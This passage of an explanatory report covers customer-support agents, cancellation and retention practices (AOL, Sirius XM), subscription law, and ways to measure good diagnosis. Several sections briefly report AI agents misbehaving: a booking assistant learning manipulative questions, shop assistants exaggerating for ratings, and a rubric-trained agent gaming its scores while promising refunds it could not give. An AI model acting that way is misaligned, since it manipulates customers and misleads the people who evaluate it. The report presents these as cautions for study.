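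Seshadri and colleagues advise comparing agents on simulated customers first, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. They suggest that developers report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated customers. They also recommend using several simulators and, where possible, people from varied backgrounds. Agreement between simulators is reassuring, but they may all be too cooperative in the same way.

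For clarifying questions, a company would also need to know how often customers volunteer the crucial detail and how often they ignore a question. It could estimate both from its own support transcripts, where the customers have real problems, and adjust the simulated customers to match.

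## When does inferring a need turn into retention pressure or selling?

Some clarifying questions in a company's transcripts come from conversations with customers who want to leave. An agent who asks "Why do you want to cancel?" may learn that a broadband line has been failing for weeks and get it repaired. Another agent may ask the same question to decide which discount to offer first. The second agent is doing retention steering, which means using a support conversation to keep a customer who wants to leave. Upselling uses similar questions to sell the customer something more expensive.

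An agent's motives can't be read from a transcript, so one easier check is whether the customer's reason for cancelling changes what the agent does next. If she says her line keeps failing, the agent should test it, and if she says she is moving abroad, the agent should cancel the service. A sales script can also vary with the reason, offering a discount to customers who mention the price and extra channels to those who are bored, so a better check is whether some reasons lead straight to cancellation.

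The customer should also be able to decline to answer. If she writes "just cancel it please" and the agent cancels, the question has taken only a few seconds of her time. An agent that rephrases the question instead is making her answer a condition of cancelling.

An offer should still appeal to a customer once she has all the facts. Half price for three months may sound attractive until she learns that the full price returns in the fourth month and that she can't leave for a year.

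It also matters who gains if the agent guesses wrong. A shop that sends boots to someone who no longer wants them will probably have to take them back. But a company that wrongly decides a subscriber would rather stay collects another month's fee, so it has less reason to correct the mistake.

An agent who tries to work out what customers need will sometimes find a need that costs the company money. The man who asked his broadband company for a faster package only needed to move his router, and the agent who worked that out lost a sale. If an agent's guesses about what customers need nearly always lead to more revenue, the company should suspect that the agent is selling rather than looking for needs.

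### AOL's save bonus

AOL was an American internet provider with more than 21 million subscribers in 2005. The Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, an agreement AOL reached with the state in December 2006, describes how AOL trained the staff who handled cancellation calls. Staff learned to assess whether they could solve a problem for the customer without cancelling the account, which sounds like ordinary diagnostic work.

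These staff, whom AOL called "save employees", had a different aim because AOL paid them bonuses for persuading customers to stay. An earlier agreement with New York, reproduced in AOL's *Petition to Reopen Proceedings and Modify Order* (2009), describes the bonuses. At various times, an employee had to save a minimum share of callers to earn any bonus, set at 48 percent in 2002 and 49 percent from August 2004. A company guide from 2003 gave the example of "Johnny Saver", who would earn a bonus of $3,115 for a month with 655 customers who stayed at least 24 hours and 320 who stayed at least 90 days. AOL might also send employees who missed the target for more training or rule them out for promotion.

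With a minimum of 48 percent, an employee who took 1,000 of these calls in a month would get no bonus for 479 saves but would qualify for one with 480. The target also didn't depend on why customers were leaving. Suppose staff could fix a problem or find a better plan for 30 of every 100 callers. To reach 48 percent, an employee would also have to keep 18 callers who would be better off leaving.

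New York's Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, concluded that some of AOL's practices had probably contributed to staff not processing cancellations properly. AOL's own monitoring confirmed that some employees had failed to honour requests. Chief Marketer's *AOL's Settlement With Eliot Spitzer* reports about 300 complaints. In it, a company spokesman describes the retention programme as a search for the "sweet spot" that would appeal to each subscriber. AOL settled in August 2005 without admitting it had broken the law, so no court tested either account.

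AOL paid $1.25 million in penalties and costs and agreed to drop the minimum save rate, have an independent company confirm each customer's decision to stay, and base bonuses only on confirmed saves. The following July, according to BetaNews' *Eliot Spitzer 'Concerned' With AOL* (2006), Spitzer questioned whether AOL was keeping to the agreement. A New York customer had reported that an AOL representative told him he couldn't cancel. A later settlement went further and ended cash incentives for saves, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $3 Million Settlement with America Online*.

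AOL had also been under a federal order since 2004 that required it to tell a customer the price before she agreed to stay, and then to mail her a confirmation letter with a cancellation form. If she cancelled within 30 days of the letter and had used the service for no more than 30 minutes since the call, AOL had to refund what she had paid in the meantime. The refund removed some of what AOL gained by keeping a customer who still wanted to leave. The usage limit was also a sensible check on the agent's inference, since someone who wanted to keep an internet connection would probably use it.

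In 2009, AOL asked to replace the letter with the independent phone check. It argued that customers can easily ignore a letter and have to pay postage to return the form. During the check, a customer who changed her mind could cancel immediately, without another attempt to keep her. But the check came right after the sales conversation, when she might still have been tired or flattered, while a letter gave her a few days to reconsider. Either method can confirm that she agreed to stay, but not that staying met her need.

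### When the customer needs to cancel more

The Florida agreement also covers customers who needed more than they had asked for. AOL had let members turn an extra screen name into a separate paid account. Some later cancelled their main account and found that AOL was still billing them for the other one. They had asked to cancel only one account, but many presumably wanted all charges to stop.

Under the agreement, AOL had to tell departing customers about any such accounts and any premium services that would continue to cost money. It also had to disclose cancellation fees and the date the cancellation took effect. The regulator was requiring next-issue avoidance in a case where anticipating the customer's next problem would lose the company revenue.

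The agreement also required the consultant to identify the customer and the account, and then confirm what the customer intended, before trying to keep her. A company could go further by cancelling first and asking afterwards. The boots customer might lose the last pair in her size if an agent cancelled by mistake, but a company can usually restart a subscription in minutes, so a mistaken cancellation does less harm and asking first is less useful. There are exceptions, such as a phone number that the customer can't get back or stored photographs that the company would delete.

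### Sirius XM's script

Sirius XM, a satellite radio company, let customers subscribe online without talking to anyone but required them to contact a live agent to cancel. New York's Attorney General sued it in December 2023. According to BK Reader's *SiriusXM Radio Sued for Trapping Consumers in Unwanted Subscriptions*, her office had found that the company trained agents to lead customers through a six-part conversation, with a series of questions followed by as many as five offers. The company's own data showed that canceling took an average of 11.5 minutes by phone and 30 minutes online. CBS News reported that the company blamed the pandemic for some of the delays and said customers could cancel many of its plans with a click.

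Sirius XM's main defence was that many people who call to cancel really want a discount. This is plausible, and if so, "cancel my subscription" often misstated what the caller needed. But a company that gives its best prices to people who threaten to leave teaches customers to make that threat. Sirius XM would then have helped produce the misleading requests, much as a help page with no button for changing an address leads a customer to cancel her order for boots.

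In *People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2024), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, quoted training materials that gave agents conflicting instructions. The company told agents to use their judgement about how many offers to make, "usually 4 or 5", and to treat every "No" as a request for more information. Customers received as many as seven offers, one at a time. In other materials, it told agents to be fast and friendly with customers who no longer wanted the service, and said it was all right to let them go. The company based agents' incentives partly on how many customers they kept, which gave them a reason to follow the first set of instructions.

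When a customer refuses a retention offer, the agent learns mostly that the customer wants to leave. Suppose 800 people ask to cancel, of whom 320 would stay for some discount and 480 simply want to go. Each offer persuades half of the remaining discount seekers, and everyone who refuses gets another offer. After the first offer, 640 people remain, and the share who simply want to go has risen from 60% to 75%.

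| Offer | People who hear it | People who accept | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 2 | 640 | 80 | 13% |
| 3 | 560 | 40 | 7% |
| 4 | 520 | 20 | 4% |
| 5 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

By the fifth offer, 96 percent of the people still listening want to leave. If each offer takes a minute, the 490 people who refuse the fifth lose about eight hours in total. The company may still profit. If a retained customer is worth $60 and a minute of the agent's time costs 50 cents, the fifth offer brings in $600 from the 10 people who accept it and costs $250.

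The agent could instead offer the best price first, which would let most discount seekers decide at once. But the company would then give some customers a larger discount than they needed to stay. Making offers one at a time avoids that, so the slow sequence serves the company even when the agent is right about what the customer wants.

### Frustrating but not deceptive

The judge rejected the claims of fraud and deception because Sirius XM had told customers they could cancel at any time by contacting an agent, and this was true. He wrote that the process "may be frustrating, but it is not deceptive." He accepted that rewarding agents for keeping customers could create conditions for fraud, but found that the company had taken repeated steps to avoid this.

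He nevertheless found that Sirius XM had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a federal law that requires companies selling subscriptions online to give customers a "simple" way to stop recurring charges. Cancelling was plainly harder than signing up. More than one offer could sometimes be acceptable, but Sirius XM made so many that they caused an unreasonable delay.

In *Matter of People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025), an appeal court, the Appellate Division, First Department, upheld the ruling. It interpreted "simple" as straightforward and convenient, and held that the company's layered script, repeated offers and pressure to accept a new plan were neither. In April 2026, the trial judge in the New York Supreme Court's *People v Sirius XM Radio LLC* (2026) barred the company from using that combination on New Yorkers who had subscribed online. The injunction doesn't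 forbid asking one question or making one offer.

The amount of compensation was still undecided, and the two sides disagreed about what customers had lost. Sirius XM argued that the harm was the time they had spent trying to cancel. The state said it would probably also seek the fees people paid after giving up on an attempt to cancel. Suppose a woman pays $15 a month, abandons a 20-minute chat in January and finally cancels in June. The company would count only the 20 minutes as her loss, while the state would probably add the $75 she paid in the meantime. The judge ordered the company to provide subscription records from January 2019 to November 2024, and rejected its argument that they were irrelevant.

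Neither decision required the judges to determine how many callers had wanted a discount. A company could be right that most of its customers wanted one and still break the law by making the rest listen to the offers.

### What American law permits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The court objected that the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. The decision was procedural and didn't establish that companies have a right to make cancelling difficult.

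The older rule is back in force, but it dates from 1973 and applies only to plans in which a seller announces each shipment in advance and sends it unless the customer refuses (Kelley Drye, *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*). In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking by asking for public comments, due by 13 April (Gibson Dunn, *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*, 2026). BCLP's *Leaving New York, Never Easy, But Now A Little Easier* (2026), from 19 November, says the agency has taken only initial steps towards restoring the vacated rule.

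The FTC continues to bring cases under ROSCA and its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists Amazon Prime and Uber among the companies the FTC has pursued. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) reports a newer suit against Toast over alleged hidden fees and subscription practices. About 30 states also have their own laws, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

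The rules differ in how much room they leave for an offer:

| Law | Offers while the customer is cancelling |
|---|---|
| ROSCA, as the FTC interpreted it in 2021 | Allowed unless they delay cancellation unreasonably |
| New York State | Not allowed to obstruct or unreasonably delay cancellation |
| New York City, since 1 October 2026 | Not allowed to impede the customer's ability to cancel |
| California, since 1 July 2025 | Allowed, but online subscribers must have a prominent "click to cancel" button |

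The California entry comes from Mondaq's *First Municipal Click to Cancel Rules on the Horizon*. Cobalt Law notes that state laws against obstructing cancellation, such as California's, explicitly allow a company to try to keep the customer or explain what they would lose by cancelling. New York City's rule is worded differently, but the firm thinks it may allow the same things.

New York State has tightened its subscription law since the first Sirius XM ruling. The judge had dismissed a claim under that law because its earlier wording let a company comply just by providing a toll-free number. Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026) explains that the amended law requires cancelling to be as easy as signing up, and possible through the same medium. Someone who subscribed on a website should no longer have to talk to an agent to cancel.

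The city's rule also shifts the cost of a wrong guess to the business. A business that breaks the rule is liable for charges after the customer's first attempt to cancel, so it can no longer count on keeping the fees of people who gave up. BCLP therefore advises companies to record attempted cancellations as well as completed ones.

None of these provisions specifically addresses asking customers why they want to cancel. An agent could probably write, "I can cancel this now. Was there a problem you'd like me to fix instead?" and cancel if the customer says no or doesn't want to discuss it. The risk of breaking the law grows if the agent won't proceed with the cancellation until the customer gives a reason, or makes another offer after the customer has refused one. A company that operates in several states could write one script that satisfies the strictest state's rules.

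### When an offer meets a need

An agent who never mentions an alternative can also fail the customer. Someone who cancels a gym membership because she has broken her leg may not know that the gym can pause it. If the agent cancels as requested without telling her, she may have to pay a joining fee when she returns. Similarly, a customer who leaves a mobile operator over the price may not know that it sells a cheaper plan.

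AOL eventually had such an alternative. By 2006, a customer might buy an internet connection from another provider but still want to keep her AOL e-mail address. That August, AOL began letting these customers keep the address, along with AOL's software and security features, for free. A consultant who asked such a customer why she was leaving could now offer her the free service, which met her need better than paying or cancelling.

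But the Florida agreement defines a save as a customer who asks to cancel, or to switch to a free account, and then agrees to keep paying. Moving her to a free account would not have counted as a save. A bonus for saves would have rewarded the consultant for persuading her to stay on the paid plan, even though she needed only the free one.

Upselling can also help the customer. If four people in the house of the man with the freezing video calls had worked online all day, the faster package might have been the right answer. An agent who checked his usage before recommending it would have served him well, but without that check the same recommendation might have been right only by luck.

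### What sales and retention figures leave out

A save rate counts a customer who stays because an agent fixed a fault the same as one who stays because an agent wore them down. Suppose agents C and D each take 100 calls from people who want to cancel. C fixes a fault for 15 callers, moves 10 to a cheaper plan, pauses five subscriptions and cancels the other 70. D gets the same results for the first 30 but also talks 18 of the other 70 into staying.

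| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed, cheaper plan or pause | 30 | 30 |
| Stayed but would be better off leaving | 0 | 18 |
| Save rate | 30% | 48% |
| Bonus at a 48% minimum | No | Yes |

Waiting longer before counting a save helps somewhat. If half of D's 18 reluctant customers leave within 90 days and everyone else stays, her rate falls to 39 percent. That is still higher than C's, because some reluctant customers stay when they forget about the subscription or dread another call. D could do worse on complaints, but customers may not complain if they think they chose to stay.

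Revenue figures are even less fair to C. Ten of her customers now pay less on cheaper plans, and the five who paused pay nothing until they resume. If D had kept those 15 people on their old plans with a short discount, she would probably have brought in more money but met fewer of their needs.

Sales figures don't record the sales an agent chose not to make. The agent who had the broadband customer move his router made no sale, while one who sold him the faster package he asked for would have earned the company money. The customer might have rated that sale highly, since he wouldn't discover that the package hadn't helped until his next call from the back bedroom. To see which agent had solved the problem, a manager would need to know where the router was.

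### AI agents that work for the seller

The vendor that supplies an AI agent may be paid when the agent prevents a cancellation. Sierra, which charges by outcome, lists prevented cancellations among the outcomes its clients can choose to pay for. A vendor paid this way has the same incentive to prevent cancellations as AOL's consultants did, and can act on it by changing the agent's instructions. If the contract counts a customer who closes the chat in frustration as a prevented cancellation, the vendor can earn more by making the agent frustrating to use.

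AI agents also remove one limit on repeated offers. In the Sirius XM example, each offer took a minute of a person's time, which cost 50 cents, so it was worth making only if at least one listener in 120 would accept. The company should therefore have stopped after the sixth offer. If an AI agent can make an offer for one cent, the threshold falls to one in 6,000, and the eleventh offer would still pay for itself. Few customers would stay in a chat that long, but those who left before finishing the cancellation might still be subscribers.

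This kind of pressure could also arise without anyone intending it. In simulations, Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to ask what looked like clarifying questions to discourage users from trips it couldn't book. A retention agent trained on how many customers it keeps could learn to ask similar questions, just as AI shop assistants trained on immediate ratings learned to exaggerate.

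Chen found that simulated non-buyers resist a sales agent less than real ones do, so tests with simulated customers may not reveal that an agent is pressuring people. A developer who tested a retention script this way would see more customers accept its offers than would in real life, and might conclude that the script was identifying a need.

In other ways, software is easier to control than a call centre. AOL had to monitor a random sample of calls to find employees who ignored cancellation requests, but a company can search every chat for a customer who wrote "cancel" more than once. It can also limit the AI agent to one optional question and one offer, and have the software complete the cancellation once the customer declines, whatever the model would write next. An instruction alone might not be enough, but Claude Opus 4.5 stopped looking for ways around an airline's ticket rule once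 the policy explained the rule's purpose. Here, the policy might explain that the question is meant to find problems the customer wants solved, and that a customer who still wants to leave should be able to do so at once.

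## Can a measure reward good diagnosis without being gamed?

Limits on questions and offers can stop an agent from pressuring customers, but they don't reward it for finding out what a customer needs. To reward that, a company needs a measure that improves when agents diagnose well and that agents can't improve more easily in some other way. Five candidate measures come closer to this than handle times or save rates.

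### Repeat contacts

The first measure counts customers who get in touch again within a set number of days. The Harvard Business Review article on delighting customers recommends 7 to 14 days. It recommends this count over first-contact resolution because the count includes customers who return with a related problem. Those customers made 22 percent of the repeat calls in its research. Bell Canada studied which problems often follow one another, trained agents to deal with the next one in advance, and cut its calls per event by 16 percent. After an Australian telecommunications company removed all productivity measures from agents' scorecards, handle time rose slightly and repeat calls fell by 58 percent, though the article gives no comparison group.

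The boots customer might never appear in this count, because she can reorder on the website or buy from another shop. Suppose instead that she phoned to cancel, reordered, and phoned again because the new parcel had gone to her old address. Webster's *First Call Resolution (FCR)* describes a dashboard that can match repeat calls by phone number or by similar summaries. Her phone number would match, but the summaries "customer cancelled order" and "parcel at wrong address" might not appear to describe the same problem.

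The length of the repeat-call window matters too. Call Centre Helper's *What is A Repeat Call?* notes that some customers call back within five minutes and others after 60 days. E Source's *Repeat calls versus first-contact resolution*, written for utilities, adds the problem that some later calls are about something else. Suppose 20 of 100 customers will call back because of a failure, after a random delay averaging seven days, and each of the 100 also has a 1 percent chance per day of calling about something unrelated. A 14-day window counts about 17 of the 20, along with 13 customers who have unrelated questions. A 30-day window counts nearly all 20, but also 26 customers with unrelated questions.

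An agent can game the count by telling a customer to "give it two weeks", and a company can by making its phone number hard to find. Counting reopened tickets, which Atlassian recommends as a check on agents who close tickets too early, has the same weakness.

### Effort, and asking later

The customer effort score, from the same article, uses one question, "How much effort did you personally have to put forth to handle your request?", answered from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Among more than 75,000 customers, the score predicted loyalty better than satisfaction did, and 94 percent of those who reported low effort intended to buy again. These were intentions rather than purchases, and the researchers' employer worked with companies that used the score. Fielding, in *Debunking the Customer Effort Score*, accepts it as a supporting indicator but not as the main measure of a service.

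The question is about the request, so the boots customer could honestly answer 1, even though most of her effort comes afterwards, when she has to order again. A clarifying question would, if anything, make her answer worse. Agents can also improve the score through wording. The lighting company Osram Sylvania taught staff to say when an item would be in stock instead of saying that it wasn't, and changes like this lowered its score from 2.8 to 2.2. The new wording gave customers useful information but didn't get them the item any sooner.

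A survey sent after the customer has tested the fix avoids some of this. The company might ask about a router after three days, and about a refund once the money is due. People rated two shopping assistants almost equally at first, but differently in hindsight. The Australian company judged its agents solely by short interviews that asked customers, in effect, whether the service had met their needs.

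The wording of a delayed survey still matters. A week later, the boots customer would say that the shop had cancelled her order correctly, and would reveal the problem only if asked, "Did you still want the boots?" The results also depend on who answers, and a company can improve them by sending the survey before slow problems appear.

### Scoring transcripts against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a language model uses to score a transcript. If one criterion is "found out why the customer wanted to cancel", the agent that immediately cancelled the boots order loses a point, even though the customer was happy and never contacted support again.

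Reviewers agree more readily on concrete criteria. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) covers practice interviews for medical students. People rating naturalness, fluency and coherence hardly agreed, with intraclass correlations between −0.13 and 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. On an exam checklist, a language model's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with people's, and 0.85 for stations where the student dealt only with the patient. These tests are small and preliminary. Broader criteria can work if reviewers share clear definitions. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, three people scored 200 complaint conversations on how fair the treatment, procedure and outcome were, and their rankings had average correlations of 0.77 to 0.83.

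Agreement doesn't prove that the criteria are right. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, scores for dialogue quality correlated at only 0.23 with how often the agents completed the task. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes automatically rewriting rubrics to increase agreement, then checking whether pairs of model judges agree more. But two models could agree perfectly and still both rate cancelling the boots order as good service. Comparing averages can also mislead. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) divides people's average scores by the models', and a ratio of 1 could hide opposite errors on individual calls.

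If an agent is scored only on whether it asks a question, it could ask every customer "What went wrong?" and then cancel regardless of the answer. The rubric should also check whether the agent used the answer.

### Audits with planted problems

In a planted-problem audit, someone poses as a customer and brings the live service a problem whose cause the auditor already knows. In the boots example, the auditor could reuse the scenario suggested for simulated customers, in which the customer mentions the wrong address only if the agent asks what is wrong.

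The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, made 420 calls to the help line of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It got accurate answers to 61 percent of the calls, inaccurate answers to 29 percent and no answer to the rest. In March 2006, the GAO made 900 calls to ten companies that sold Medicare drug plans, and assessed courtesy separately from accuracy. Most staff were prompt and polite, but they gave complete and accurate answers only a third of the time, CBS News reported.

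In May 2006, the White House disputed another GAO study of the help line. It objected that the test callers weren't real beneficiaries, and said Medicare's own monitoring of a random sample of calls had found 93 percent of answers accurate. Test calls and monitoring measure different things. Auditors choose their questions, which may be harder than usual, while someone monitoring a real call can't check the answer against facts the caller never mentioned.

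Audits in medicine come closer to testing diagnosis. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* describes 400 visits to doctors by actors playing patients whose medical problems were related to their circumstances. Doctors who overlooked the clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatment, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit. These lapses wouldn't have shown up in medical records. Other audits found that nearly a third of the physical examination steps in the records had never taken place.

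An audit should score the questions as well as the answer. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, health workers in rural China covered only 30 percent of the essential questions and examinations when seeing someone posing as a patient with diabetes. Of those who gave a diagnosis, 80 percent still diagnosed diabetes, but only 34 percent of the treatment plans were correct.

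Agents could game an audit by spotting the auditors, whose accounts may have no history. They could also ask every customer about the address, so some auditors, like some simulated customers, should pose as customers who really want to cancel. Each contact takes staff time, but a few can reveal a large difference between agents. If agent A solves 60 percent of planted problems and agent B solves 90 percent, ten contacts with each would put B ahead about 11 times in 12.

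### One combined objective

A company can also combine several measures and train an AI agent on the result. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, did this at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Their method, InteractCS-RL, trains an agent to handle complaints about cold, missing or late food. Its only form of compensation is a voucher, and the researchers wanted it to give one in fewer than 30 percent of conversations. Its objective is:

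> maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ δ

Here π is the agent's way of behaving, J_R is the total reward it can expect, J_C is its average cost and δ is the limit on that cost. In training, each turn gets a score:

> score = outcome + quality of the turn − λ × (1 if the agent issues a voucher, otherwise 0)

The outcome is a simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation. A language model scores the quality of a turn as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several principles. On one of them, a turn earns credit for asking a targeted question when information is missing, and gets 0 for proposing a solution too soon or asking about something the customer has already explained.

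The penalty weight, λ, changes during training. At each step, the program calculates the error e, which is the current voucher rate minus the limit:

> new λ = λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all errors so far) + K_D × (change in e)

The three K values are fixed settings, and λ stays between zero and a maximum. If the agent gives vouchers in 40 percent of conversations, e is 0.10 and the penalty rises, but it can fall again if the agent stays below the limit. The sum corrects a rate that stays slightly too high for a long time, and the last term responds to sudden changes.

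The table shows results for the harder of two sets of simulated customers.

| Agent | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Same model, trained to imitate past conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% |
| Same model, InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% |

Tests on a smaller model show what each part of the score contributes. With the full score, satisfaction was 2.74 and the voucher rate was 30.8 percent, just over the limit. Removing the penalty raised the voucher rate to 38.8 percent, while using a fixed penalty lowered it to 24.6 percent but also reduced satisfaction to 2.52. Rewarding only the quality of each turn raised the logic score slightly, from 10.07 to 10.21 out of 12, but reduced satisfaction to 2.42. Training an agent only on a rubric can therefore improve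 its rubric scores even as it becomes less helpful to customers.

All of this satisfaction comes from a language model playing the customer, and the judge makes mistakes too. In one published conversation, the trained agent promises to "initiate the refund process immediately", although under its instructions it can't give refunds. The rubric deducts a point for refund promises, but the judge gave the agent 12 out of 12 for logic.

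The second caution is that penalising each turn would discourage clarifying questions. Gao and colleagues say that "protracted dialogue", like unnecessary compensation, turns a resolution into a "false success". Their formula penalises only vouchers, but another developer could easily add a penalty for each turn. The judge already gives no credit for general quality to a turn of three sentences or more.

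The limit on vouchers also stays the same no matter how many customers deserve one. If 45 of every 100 customers received spoiled food, an agent that kept to the limit would refuse at least 15 of them. AOL's minimum save rate had a similar flaw.

A company could use the same structure for cancelled orders. The outcome could be whether the order ended in the right state, with a limit on needless questions asked of customers who really wanted to cancel. Both require knowing what each customer needed, which is easy with planted problems but difficult with real customers.

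### What is hard to put into a formula

One difficulty is that customers may not put a need into words until someone asks about it. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study of specialist medical care, participants described 25 cases where they took a patient's circumstances into account. In 72 percent of these, something the patient said alerted them, most often resistance to a proposed treatment. They also described nine cases where they realised only afterwards that they had overlooked something.

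A reviewer can't find an unspoken need in a transcript, and an auditor who plants a need to test an agent can use only one she has already put into words. Effort scores cover only the customer's request. Repeat contacts are a better measure, because customers can come back without knowing how to describe what is wrong. A follow-up interview may be the first time anyone helps them describe it.

A good question should also get credit for the difference it made, but this is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the question. The customer can't report that in a survey, and a reviewer has to guess. An audit can compare two agents directly by giving them the same planted problem. A company can also randomly assign real customers to two versions of an AI agent and compare repeat contacts or later survey answers. The difficulty is therefore serious for a single conversation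 but much less so for averages over thousands.

The third difficulty is that a question's value depends on facts missing from the record. "Are you travelling soon?" helps a customer who is flying to Turkey on Friday, but not one who is staying at home. A model that scores the transcript and account has no more information about her trip than the agent had. Repeat contacts and effort scores may reflect the consequences, but they don't show which question would have helped. An auditor knows the missing fact because she invented it, but she can't tell from the audit how many real customers are about to travel. To find that out, the company would have to ask a random sample of customers who changed plans.

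### Judgement and weak incentives

For work that is hard to measure, economists have long recommended combining weak bonuses with a manager's judgement. The theory in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) starts from a measure that only sometimes moves with the value of the work. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of the American retailer Sears, which paid car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs.

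Let μ be how much an employee's effort raises the measure, compared with how much it raises the value of her work. On average μ is 1, but it varies from day to day, and she knows its value before she decides how hard to work. The best bonus, as a share of what a perfect measure would deserve, is:

> bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of μ)

Suppose that on half of all calls, hurrying raises the measure twice as much as it raises the value of the work (μ = 2), and on the other half it barely raises the measure (μ close to 0). The variance of μ is then about 1, so the bonus should be half as large. The multitask model led to no bonus for speed at all because it assumed that agents could freely swap diagnosis for speed.

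A manager can use judgement to reward what the measure leaves out, but a court can't enforce a promise to pay for "good diagnosis". Baker and colleagues therefore assume that the employer keeps its word only if being trusted is worth more than the money it would save by breaking it. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a promised bonus of $1,000 is believable only if being trusted earns the employer at least $100 a year. Their main real-world example is Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Its workers got about half their pay for the number of items they made and the rest as a bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

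Supervisors' ratings can also be biased. In *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka compared ratings with more objective measures of performance in call-centre data, and found that supervisors were more generous in smaller teams, where they presumably knew people better. Having someone check the supervisors may not solve this. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Topel and Prendergast (1993) warn that direct monitoring can create "yes men", and suggest indirect remedies such as tying wages to jobs.

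Judging performance also takes time. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) describes an experiment at a German bank whose branch managers had been dividing bonuses by judgement alone. The bank gave some managers figures for the profit each employee brought in. Profits rose by more than 5 percent in larger branches, where managers have less attention for each employee. Some employees also seem to have put off sales until the bank began counting them individually.

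The bank's figures covered employees' profit contributions fairly completely, so the result doesn't support paying agents for short calls, but it does suggest giving supervisors better information. A support manager could use each agent's planted-problem results and linked repeat contacts as evidence when setting a modest bonus.

When the support agent is an AI, its vendor takes the employee's place in this theory. A client could pay the vendor a flat fee, perhaps with a small charge per resolution, and audit how well the agent finds customers' problems before deciding whether to renew. This gives the vendor a reason to care about diagnosis without giving it a formula to exploit, as long as the client can realistically switch to another vendor.
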